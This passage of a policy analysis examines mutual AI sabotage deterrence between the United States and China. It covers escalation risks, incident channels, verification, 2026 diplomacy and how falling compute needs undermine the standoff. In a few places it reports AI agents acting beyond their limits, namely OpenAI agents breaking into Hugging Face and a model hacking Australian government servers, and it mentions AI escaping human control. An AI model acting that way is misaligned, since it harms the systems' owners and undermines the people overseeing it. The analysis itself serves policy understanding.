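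- **Type shift.** A government's intentions change when new officials take over or current ones change their minds. Today's leaders may be sincere, but an adversary has to worry about whoever will hold the advantage later, and may suspect that such power corrupts.

The Chinese Communist Party could see Amodei's hope of spreading democracy as trampling on its interests, even without military force. Aschenbrenner's promise to leave the party in power may not reassure it, because a future American president could break that promise.

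### How a limited attack could grow

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a saboteur to escalate no more than it has to. The conflict could still escalate much further if the rival misunderstands the saboteur's actions, or if the saboteur has its own reasons to skip milder measures.

A government that finds intruders in its computers cannot easily tell whether they are copying files, damaging a training run, or preparing to shut down the network in the first hours of a war, because all three begin with the same kind of break-in. If it wrongly assumes the worst, it will respond to an attack that nobody planned.

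Sabotage that the target doesn't notice can also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, and that both sides might then expect to win. This is Fearon's problem of hidden strength. Suppose the two states are disputing something worth 1, and war would cost each 0.05. The saboteur thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, so it will not settle for less than 0.75. Its target, unaware of the sabotage, thinks its own chance is 50 percent and will not settle for less than 0.45. Those demands add up to 1.2, so no division satisfies both. The saboteur could correct the target's estimate by revealing the sabotage, but then the target would repair the damage.

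Mild attacks warn the target, so a government that is desperate to stop a project, or short of time, may start with a severe one. Suppose a cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, and a surprise missile strike has a 90 percent chance. If the cyberattack fails, the target disperses its chips, and the missiles' chance falls to 60 percent. Trying the cyberattack first then stops the project 80 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), compared with 90 percent for going straight to missiles.

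A government may also escalate to protect its reputation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that states may consider firing missiles at a data center to uphold deterrence, which would risk nuclear escalation. If a state has announced a red line and its cyberattacks have failed, doing nothing would show its rivals that the threat was empty.

Some nonviolent measures to slow a rival's AI project can raise the risk of a war over territory. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest blocking the rival's chip supply as one such measure. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China within an hour. The moderator said that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

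**A state could retaliate against the wrong country.** Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody learns who did it, but the project's owner will still look for someone to punish. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a large missile strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might remain covert. If American officials are 75 percent sure that China ruined a training run and retaliate, there is a one in four chance that they are attacking a government that did nothing. China would then see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and might respond.

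A third state that would benefit from a clash between Washington and Beijing could sabotage one of them and leave clues pointing to the other. Rendall and colleagues expect AGI to make deception easier on a broad scale, including deception by outsiders. An AI could also carry out an attack that no government ordered, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A foreign victim might find it hard to believe that the AI's owner had not planned the attack.

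Sabotage of an AI project could also disrupt nuclear command. Armed forces need computers, electricity and communications to detect an attack and pass on orders. Companies that began with online shops or search engines now work closely with militaries, as The Intercept (2026) noted after Iran bombed Amazon's data centers. A data center that trains AI models might therefore also process military data, and a saboteur might not know that. Malicious software can also spread beyond its target.

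If sabotage blinded part of a nuclear power's warning system, its leaders might think that an attack on their missiles was about to begin. Fearon doubts that such an attack could succeed, but his reasons might not calm the leaders in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch their own weapons. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought its rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent.

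Automating launch decisions would leave less time to correct a mistake. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will control these decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would follow such a rule. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching nuclear weapons if an attack killed the leadership. A system that treated broken communications as evidence of such an attack could mistake a cyberattack for one. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might make more rational decisions than frightened people, but adversaries can manipulate today's models, and officials may rely on them too much.

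**Weaker powers.** Russia has a huge nuclear arsenal but no leading AI laboratory, so it has little prospect of winning the race. Weakness alone doesn't make preventive war more attractive. A state with a smaller income would still have a threshold of 44 percent if war destroyed the same share of that income. But Russia cannot lower the danger by speeding up its own research, and it may have to fear domination by either the United States or China. If each of them has a 25 percent chance of achieving dominance, each faces a 25 percent chance of being dominated by the other, while Russia faces a 50 percent chance.

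Russia might fear a Chinese victory less than an American one, which would lower its total. But its rivals could not answer its sabotage in kind. Rendall and colleagues add that automated nuclear launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Most discussions of MAIM focus on Washington and Beijing, but a state that has given up on winning may have the strongest reason to stop others from winning.

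### Whether ambiguity is more dangerous than speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals have built or intend, or what would provoke them. Her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues draws on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. When states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst. She cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba under deep uncertainty.

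Kreps concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Governments would need to see signs of each other's progress, such as published test results and the amount of compute in use, but not each other's secret code. Once AGI arrived, it could help them manage crises. For example, it might simulate how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or warn leaders that the other side would misread a planned move. Rival states could run separate systems with shared standards, and even partial agreement between their forecasts would give diplomats a common starting point.

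Shortening the ambiguous period can reduce the total risk of war. If misjudgment creates a 2 percent chance of war each year, the total risk is about 33 percent over 20 ambiguous years but only about 10 percent over five. That advantage disappears if hurrying makes each year four times as dangerous, because five years at 8 percent bring a total risk of about 34 percent.

Brundage thinks that hurrying makes each year more dangerous. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes delayed releases for many months. He also expects crises to be more likely when change is fast and complex. Kreps accepts that secretly built systems close to AGI could fail unpredictably and add to the ambiguity, so she wants speed only with transparency.

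Her remedy works much better for the problem of hidden strength than for the commitment problem. In the two-state example, the threatened state knows exactly how powerful its rival may become and still prefers war once p is high enough. Greater openness could calm a government that overestimates its rival, but it could also show a government that its fears are justified. A faster race leaves less time to catch up or negotiate, and Burdette and Demelash think rapid change is one of the conditions under which a preventive attack is most likely.

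The Cold War crises do not settle the question either, because power was shifting quickly while both sides were uncertain. By the later 1960s, each superpower had forces that could survive a first strike, and this may explain the greater calm more than better information does.

Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. The speedup METR measured at Anthropic suggests the ambiguous period may be much shorter than she expected. The disagreement among METR's staff also shows how hard it would be to provide the transparency she wants, and that fast progress may not produce a shared view of how close anyone is to AGI.

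Her worry applies to MAIM in any case. Mazarr objects that the strategy would mean "locking in a mutual threat to start a war over ambiguous conditions". A government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects must keep deciding whether one has become dangerous for as long as conditions remain ambiguous.

### The dispute over strikes on Chinese data centers

In September 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew criticism for discussing attacks on Chinese data centers in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on August 27. Its author was Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at CNAS. He assumed for the sake of argument that AGI was imminent or already existed, and asked how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

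*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), which drew on South China Morning Post coverage, described Stokes as wanting the United States to prepare for strikes on China's data centers. An article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 went further in its headline, *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), which means roughly "Extremely reckless: US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centers". The article's summary is milder and describes CNAS as publicly discussing such strikes.

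None of the nine recommendations in Stokes's report is to attack China. The closest is for the United States to run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes also recommends preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, diplomatic channels with China on AI, better tracking of progress toward AGI, and measures to keep American resources from helping Chinese AI.

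He suggests that China might make a surprise breakthrough, and that the United States would then have to weigh diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, possibly before China had finished its AGI. Wilkins quotes him as saying that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He is much more cautious about military strikes. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, quotes him as calling them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

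At an online event on September 3, he went a step beyond the written recommendation. He said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He was proposing that they plan for a possible attack, as governments do for many wars they hope to avoid, not that they launch one.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, answered that bombing data centers because of how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between nuclear powers. His objection applies to preventive strikes in general, and the two-state example supports it whenever a strike carries a substantial risk of nuclear war. But it does not show that officials should avoid thinking about whether to strike. Officials who first consider this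 during a crisis may have only days to judge the evidence and the likely response.

Planning can also do harm, because Beijing may mistake an exercise for a sign that Washington intends to attack. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo, made by the private company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. They might read a former official's report in a similar way. If Chinese leaders conclude that Washington is preparing to bomb their data centers, they have reason to hide and disperse their AI projects, and American officials would then know less about those projects.

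An exercise would also need to include the uncertainty a real president would face. Stokes divides the approach to AGI into phases, such as one state being on the cusp while the other is still behind. He warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. Officials would then have to decide whether to attack without knowing whether China was about to build AGI, was still years away, or already had a working system that could respond.

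## What could stop or reverse an escalation?

An off-ramp is a step that lets rivals stop or reverse an escalation without either being defeated. Which off-ramp will work depends on why they are escalating. Governments may escalate over AI because they misread an event, answer each attack with a bigger one, fear domination, or expect the other side to cheat. A phone call can clear up a misreading, but it cannot calm a government that has correctly concluded that its rival is about to dominate it. Governments have to prepare most off-ramps before a crisis starts.

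### Misread events

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. If a laboratory's model broke into foreign computers on its own, a similar channel for AI incidents would let the laboratory's government warn the victim before the victim treated the break-in as an attack.

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked Australian government servers. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that this raised the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts without a political decision. A Chinese ministry that found the same intrusion would have had much more reason than Australia, an American ally, to suspect that someone had ordered it.

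A channel needs people on duty at both ends who can reach their leaders quickly, and a shared idea of what deserves a call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the US and Chinese governments should get used to talking before they have an emergency. Without that habit, one side may not answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused.

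A channel can also disappear when the officials who run it leave office. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Even a call that gets through may achieve little, because a government will deny responsibility whether or not it is guilty. To be believed, the caller has to offer something that a guilty government would find hard to fake.

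### Reprisals that keep growing

Two governments that only want to hit back equally hard can still escalate. Suppose a cyberattack does 10 units of harm, and each government overestimates the harm it has suffered by 30 percent. Each reply is then 1.3 times as harmful as the attack before it, and the sixth attack does about 37 units. If both had agreed to do no more than half the harm they thought they had suffered, each reply would be at most 0.65 times as harmful as the last, and the sixth attack would do at most about 1 unit.

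Nobody can measure harm precisely enough to set a limit on it, so agreed limits usually name targets and methods. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, through several crises. The United States and China could agree not to attack power stations, hospitals, nuclear command systems and data centers that only serve ordinary customers, and could rule out missile strikes on any AI project. In a crisis, an attack that respected these limits would show that the attacker did not want to escalate further. A leader under pressure to respond could also do so within the limits, without forcing the other side to retaliate.

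Such limits are hard to combine with MAIM. A list that protected every data center would remove the threat MAIM depends on. If the list protected only ordinary data centers, a government could hide its most dangerous project in one of them. Many data centers serve both banks and armed forces, so the two sides might never agree on which are ordinary. A government can also break the limits by accident if its malware spreads further than intended.

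### Fear of domination

A government that expects to lose everything needs a reason to believe that losing the race would be bearable. The winner can promise it a share of the benefits, but the government has to believe the promise. The larger the promised share, the less sure it has to be that the winner will keep paying. In the earlier example of two states sharing an income, a state certain of being dominated would accept 0.28 of the income per period rather than fight, but only if it were about 99 percent sure that the winner would keep paying. If the winner promised half of the income, being 56 percent sure would be enough.

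Trust also matters less if the weaker state already holds what the winner promised it. The winner can cut off access to an AI system that runs on its own computers at any time, but it cannot easily take back a copy that runs on the weaker state's chips. However, the weaker state could use that copy to develop weapons, so the winner would probably keep its most valuable models to itself.

Mazarr suggests that the United States show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, so that other countries do not conclude that it plans to subjugate them. A record of restraint takes years to build, and a later president could abandon the policy. During a crisis, the leading state could give up a project that its rival finds especially frightening, such as an effort to track the rival's missile submarines. The rival could see some parts of that effort stop, such as naval patrols.

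### Fear of cheating

Two governments may keep racing even though both want to slow down, because each expects the other to cheat. A joint pause becomes possible if each can check that the other is holding back, for instance by confirming that chips are switched off. Inspectors would need to know the sites before the crisis, and both sides would need to have agreed on what to check.

The checks also have to detect a violation early enough for the other state to respond. Suppose a state secretly restarts its project and would need six months to build a dangerous system. If its rival needs two months to notice and one to restart its own work, the cheater has a three-month head start. If the rival needs five months to notice, it can do almost nothing before the cheater finishes.

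The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran followed this logic. It was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so that other countries would have time to act on a warning. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 anyway. A government that doesn't want a deal can leave it even when good verification shows that its rival is complying.

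### Two RAND alternatives to MAIM

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. He thinks MAIM is designed for a sudden grab for total power, when the greater danger is a long series of smaller threats. He expects gradual, uneven progress, partly because biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for even a very intelligent AI to master in one step, and because discoveries take years to test and turn into products. He also says that, by most reports, Chinese experts don't think a moment of strategic defeat is approaching and care as much about using AI as about having the best model.

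He instead expects threats such as a terrorist using AI to invent a pathogen, AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, and models that cause harm spontaneously. He thought the pathogen could come within months. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face is an example of spontaneous harm. Bombing another country's data centers would do little about most of these threats.

The strategy has four elements:

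- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington makes this official doctrine. They also work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- **Intelligence.** The United States learns as much as it can about AI programs in China and elsewhere, and gets better at detecting escaped AI and tracing attacks. Mazarr expects this to matter more than intelligence about foreign armies.
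- **Staying level.** The United States keeps investing in AI and in its use across society, so that it never falls far enough behind to act out of desperation.
- **Resilience.** The country protects its AI projects, and also its infrastructure and computer networks. It trains the public, prepares for disaster recovery and practices running essential services when some systems are down. It also invests in alignment and control.

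Mazarr considers resilience the most important element and admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments don't trust each other enough. Resilience is also meant to preserve many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker expects to escape the consequences.

Some of the elements conflict. The United States would try to see everything in China's AI projects while hiding its own, and if China did the same, both would know less about each other's projects. Keeping the two countries level could also restart the race, because if each government feels safe only when it is slightly ahead, both will keep speeding up.

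The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, depends less on how AI develops. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack does not have to launch at the first warning, because it can still respond afterward. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States in a similar position. They think the main danger is the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because it drives an all-out race.

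Their strategy calls for a more resilient AI ecosystem and for new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The aim is to avoid disaster however AGI arrives and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterward. A government could follow the strategy without knowing who was ahead or how close anyone was to AGI. That would be useful, given how much METR's staff disagreed about the pace of research inside a single company.

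Mazarr's proposal and the Rideout strategy both advise the United States, which is currently ahead. They would be much harder to carry out for a state that believes it is losing. MAIM gives such a state the option of sabotaging the leader. Mazarr's proposal would require it to keep its promise not to attack while its rival pulls away, work hard to catch up, and trust that no single moment will bring defeat. The Rideout strategy would require it to put survival ahead of winning and spend its money on withstanding and countering whatever the winner builds.

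Both proposals have the advantage that a state can provide much of its own resilience. In the two-state example, the 0.28 that would prevent a war depends on the winner's promise. If the losing state could secure 0.2 through its own defenses, it would prefer war only if the chance of domination were above about 74 percent, compared with 44 percent for a state left with nothing. A state that could secure 0.28 would never prefer war.

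Resilience requires defenses that work against a much more capable AI, and enough time to build them. Recursive AI self-improvement that took months might finish before a country had rebuilt its power grid. Poorer states could not afford as much protection. Resilience also offers less to a government that mainly fears an AI escaping human control, because it would not stop a rival from building an AI that could escape.

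The strategies could also clash, since a Chinese government that believed in MAIM might treat American hardening as a bid for dominance.

### What governments have agreed, and what they have only said

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The current talks began after President Trump visited China in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI.

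Chinese and US officials discussed AI in September, alongside trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments published lists of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) includes an AI dialogue, with another round in November, an agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents, and a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House version, which has the same dialogue and channel but uses the term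 "Super Intelligence" for their subject. This is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the American text doesn't show that Washington meant superintelligence in the usual sense.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

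Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed worldwide AI rules.

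The gap between spoken and written commitments is widest on military AI. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Xinhua's Russian-language account of the meeting, Xi says only that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control.

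Bessent's wording is also loose. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". An automated cyberattack on a data center would break the first rule, but might not count as a "major" action under the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

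Britain wants a wider agreement. On November 30, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would rest on four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
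- independent experts check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting international agreement ahead of a British AI law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that the plan needs support from the United States and China, and that Trump's opposition to global regulation makes American support doubtful.

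| Commitment | Status in early December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | In both governments' written statements | Any agreed limits on AI |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both wrote that they agreed to establish it | Who answers, and what follows an alert |
| Military crisis communication | China wrote that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum | The memorandum |
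| "Minimum guardrails" | Reported after the Shenzhen meeting | Their content |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions | Bessent said that the leaders agreed | Any explanation of how it will work |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal | A text and other countries' agreement |

Almost everything the United States and China have put in writing about stopping an escalation deals with misread events. They have published no agreed limits on attacking AI projects, no plan for sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and no joint restraint that either could verify. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could eventually cover some of these gaps.

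Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the September results as an effort to make stability last longer by relying less on the two leaders' personal relationship (quoted in ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But working-level contacts can also be lost, as Geneva shows.

### A training run fails in a tense month

Imagine that American and Chinese warships have collided near Taiwan. Two weeks later, thousands of chips fail at an American laboratory that is training its most capable model, and the model's performance drops sharply. American officials know that Chinese hackers have been inside the laboratory's network before.

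The failures could be an accident, since large training runs often break down. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Officials therefore have to ask whether this group of failures is unusual enough to suggest sabotage. Suppose sabotage would produce such a pattern 60 percent of the time and ordinary faults would produce it 10 percent of the time. In a calm month, officials might have put the chance of sabotage at 5 percent before the failures, which would raise it to 24 percent. After the collision they start at 20 percent, and the same failures raise it to 60 percent.

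If a government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an incident was sabotage, and is 75 percent sure that China would be responsible for any sabotage, then by its estimate the chance that China did it is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent. Much of what happens next depends on what the two governments have prepared.

| Decision | Without the arrangements | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: act now or investigate? | The laboratory loses three months of a six-month lead, so officials feel they must act | The laboratory restarts from a saved copy at another site and loses ten days, so investigators have time |
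| Washington: is China responsible? | Officials rely on old intrusions and their own suspicions | They ask Beijing for evidence through a channel it answers |
| Washington: how to respond? | It disables a Chinese data center that also serves hospitals | Any reprisal stays within agreed limits |
| Beijing: what is Washington planning? | It sees American cyber forces on alert and projects moving to hidden sites, and prepares to strike first | Washington explains the alert in advance, and both sides pause their largest training runs and check that the other has |

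A denial from Beijing would hardly help. If a guilty government would deny it 95 percent of the time and an innocent one always would, the probability that Beijing is guilty falls only from 45 to about 44 percent. But suppose the chips came from a faulty batch, and Beijing sends records of the same failures in its own data centers. If an innocent government could supply convincing records 40 percent of the time and a guilty one could fake them 4 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 8 percent.

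Suppose that China did sabotage the run, because its leaders thought the new model would soon be able to do AI research on its own. The channel is still useful, since China can explain what it fears without confessing. The United States can tell the public that the chips were faulty, so neither government looks defeated. But if the laboratory restarts the run, China has the same reason to sabotage it. To end the crisis, the United States would have to reduce that fear, for example by offering a limit on automated research that China could check, and China would have to accept a similar limit.

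In December 2026, the governments would have little of this. By Bessent's account, each side would use the incident channel to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. If an American official called to ask whether China had attacked a training run, that would fall outside this purpose, and Beijing might not have anyone ready to answer.

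## Does mutual deterrence end the dangerous period or only postpone it?

Even if the United States and China got through every crisis without either building a superintelligence, someone could still build one later, so the acute risk period would continue until something else ended it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and say the standoff they describe "is not meant to persist for decades". They want it to give way to a slow intelligence recursion, with several states supervising it together and sharing the benefits.

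### From a standoff to a joint project

Under the plan, states would jointly carry out the activity they threaten to sabotage. Several things would have to happen first, and the threat of sabotage helps with some much more than with others.

| What has to happen | What the threat of sabotage contributes |
|---|---|
| States give up bids for dominance | This is its main purpose, if rivals believe the threat |
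| States can check one another's projects | A reason to accept inspections, but no working methods |
| Researchers learn to keep a recursion under control | Time |
| States agree who supervises the recursion, how fast it goes and who can stop it | Bargaining power for states that are behind |
| Each state trusts that it will get its share of the benefits | Little, since sabotage may stop working once the AI is powerful |
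| Outsiders do not start projects of their own | A threat against them, which would have to continue |

Sharing the benefits is probably the hardest step. While the joint recursion is under way, a partner that suspects cheating can still threaten to disable it. Once a superintelligence exists, whoever controls it may be able to ignore that threat, and the promise to share becomes as hard to trust as any promise from a state that has become much stronger.

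Rules built into the chips might help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two kinds of assurance that states could use such rules to give each other. The broader one is that AI projects will leave the balance of power among the major states roughly unchanged. The narrower one allows the balance to shift, but no state's AI may threaten another's sovereignty, above all by undermining its nuclear deterrent. The narrower assurance looks easier to give because the states need not grow equally fast. It would be hard to enforce, though, because a superintelligence that does every kind of research would also learn things that help find submarines.

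### Progress that sabotage does not stop

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence would slow AI without halting it. AI improves partly through better algorithms and better chips, and neither depends on gathering huge numbers of chips in one place. They argue that eventually nobody will need a big data center to go beyond today's best AI. They think escalation is quite plausible if the rival states are still threatening each other by then.

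Past attempts to sabotage weapons programs also suggest that sabotage mostly buys time. Barnett and Scher list three cases: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany never got the bomb, but it also lost the war. Iran kept enriching uranium until a negotiated agreement limited it for a few years, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. AI should be harder to hold back than any of these programs because the compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling, while a bomb needs about as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago.

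### How fast the number of chips falls

Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today. If developers get three times as much out of each chip every year, the system will need about 11,000 chips in two years and 1,200 in four. One hiding place that Scher and Thiergart imagined was an ordinary-looking building with about 5,000 chips. The project would fit there in less than three years.

An annual tripling is close to several estimates. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a gain of about 3 times a year from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both alongside Dario Amodei's guess of 4 and examines what the figures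 measure.

The uncertainty is large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and adds a further 1.3 times a year for cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach each score on an index of AI ability, and finds that this minimum halves every two months.

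The table repeats the calculation at these rates. The 4.2 row combines the 3.22 gain with cheaper hardware, so it gives the project's cost as a number of chips at today's price.

| Yearly gain | Chips needed after two years | After four years | When 5,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 times | 42,000 | 18,000 | 6.9 years |
| 3 times | 11,000 | 1,200 | 2.7 years |
| 4.2 times | 5,700 | 320 | 2.1 years |
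| 6 times | 2,800 | 77 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 28 | Fewer than 1 | 9 months |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for a standoff. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* thinks 60× per year is too high and 3× too low, because the lower figure leaves out distillation and training done after pretraining. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, so it works only if somebody has already built the stronger one. If deterrence had worked, nobody would have built the dangerous system, and the first project to try would have no stronger model to distill from.

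A standoff might also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most measured progress may come from developers using more compute. Two changes, the transformer network design and a better balance between model size and training data, could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and both matter more at larger scale. If that is right, limiting the size of training runs would also slow efficiency gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests instead that most of the gains may come from better training data. Limiting chips would do much less to stop those improvements, and data are easy to copy.

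The chip count could also fall faster. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. If efficiency research sped up as much, the count would fall from 100,000 to 1,200 in two years instead of four.

The supply of chips would also keep growing, because states under MAIM give up only bids for dominance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms together increase AI's effective compute about tenfold each year. If the world's chips could support 20 dangerous projects today and followed that trend, they could support 2,000 in two years.

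*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments trying to control AI through compute will eventually face dangerous training on small, unmonitored clusters. If a single consumer chip were ever enough for such training, control through compute would probably be infeasible. A red line under MAIM would also have to keep dropping. A line at 100,000 chips affects a handful of giant projects, but two years later the equivalent line would be at 11,000 chips and would affect many ordinary businesses.

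### An agreed halt instead

Barnett and Scher think that the stability of Threat of Sabotage, their version of MAIM, depends on three things:

- how well states can see one another's projects;
- how well they can sabotage them;
- the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to get secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI.

To stop a project, rivals have to notice and disable it within its breakout time. Suppose they need five months and a breakout takes twelve. If better software shortens the breakout time by a third each year, it falls to eight months after one year, a little over five after two, and less than four after three. By then the project would be finished before rivals could stop it. Barnett and Scher also worry that sabotage methods could run out.

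States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That may not be enough if they have already built AI that can do AI research, because a state with such AI could break out quickly even with few chips. They might then have to delete their best models, which Barnett and Scher expect to be difficult to verify. A standoff that began before AI could do research on its own would therefore be much easier to maintain than one that began afterward.

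They prefer an agreed halt in two stages. Governments would first pause dangerous AI work and build the means to monitor chips. A moratorium would follow, lasting years, decades or even centuries, until people had good reason to think that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Harmless uses of AI, for instance in medicine, would continue. A single international project, modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN, might also develop advanced AI slowly.

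| Barnett and Scher's rating of each risk | Threat of Sabotage | Agreed halt |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | Middle | Low |
| Terrorists or other reckless actors misuse it | Low | Low |
| War between great powers | High | Low |
| A bad regime becomes permanent | Middle | Middle |

Commercial incentives explain part of the gap in the first row. Even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither wanted dominance, they might still rush toward superintelligence to make money, and a halt would forbid that. Under a halt, governments could also discourage research into more efficient training. Under MAIM, companies could continue that research, which undermines MAIM.

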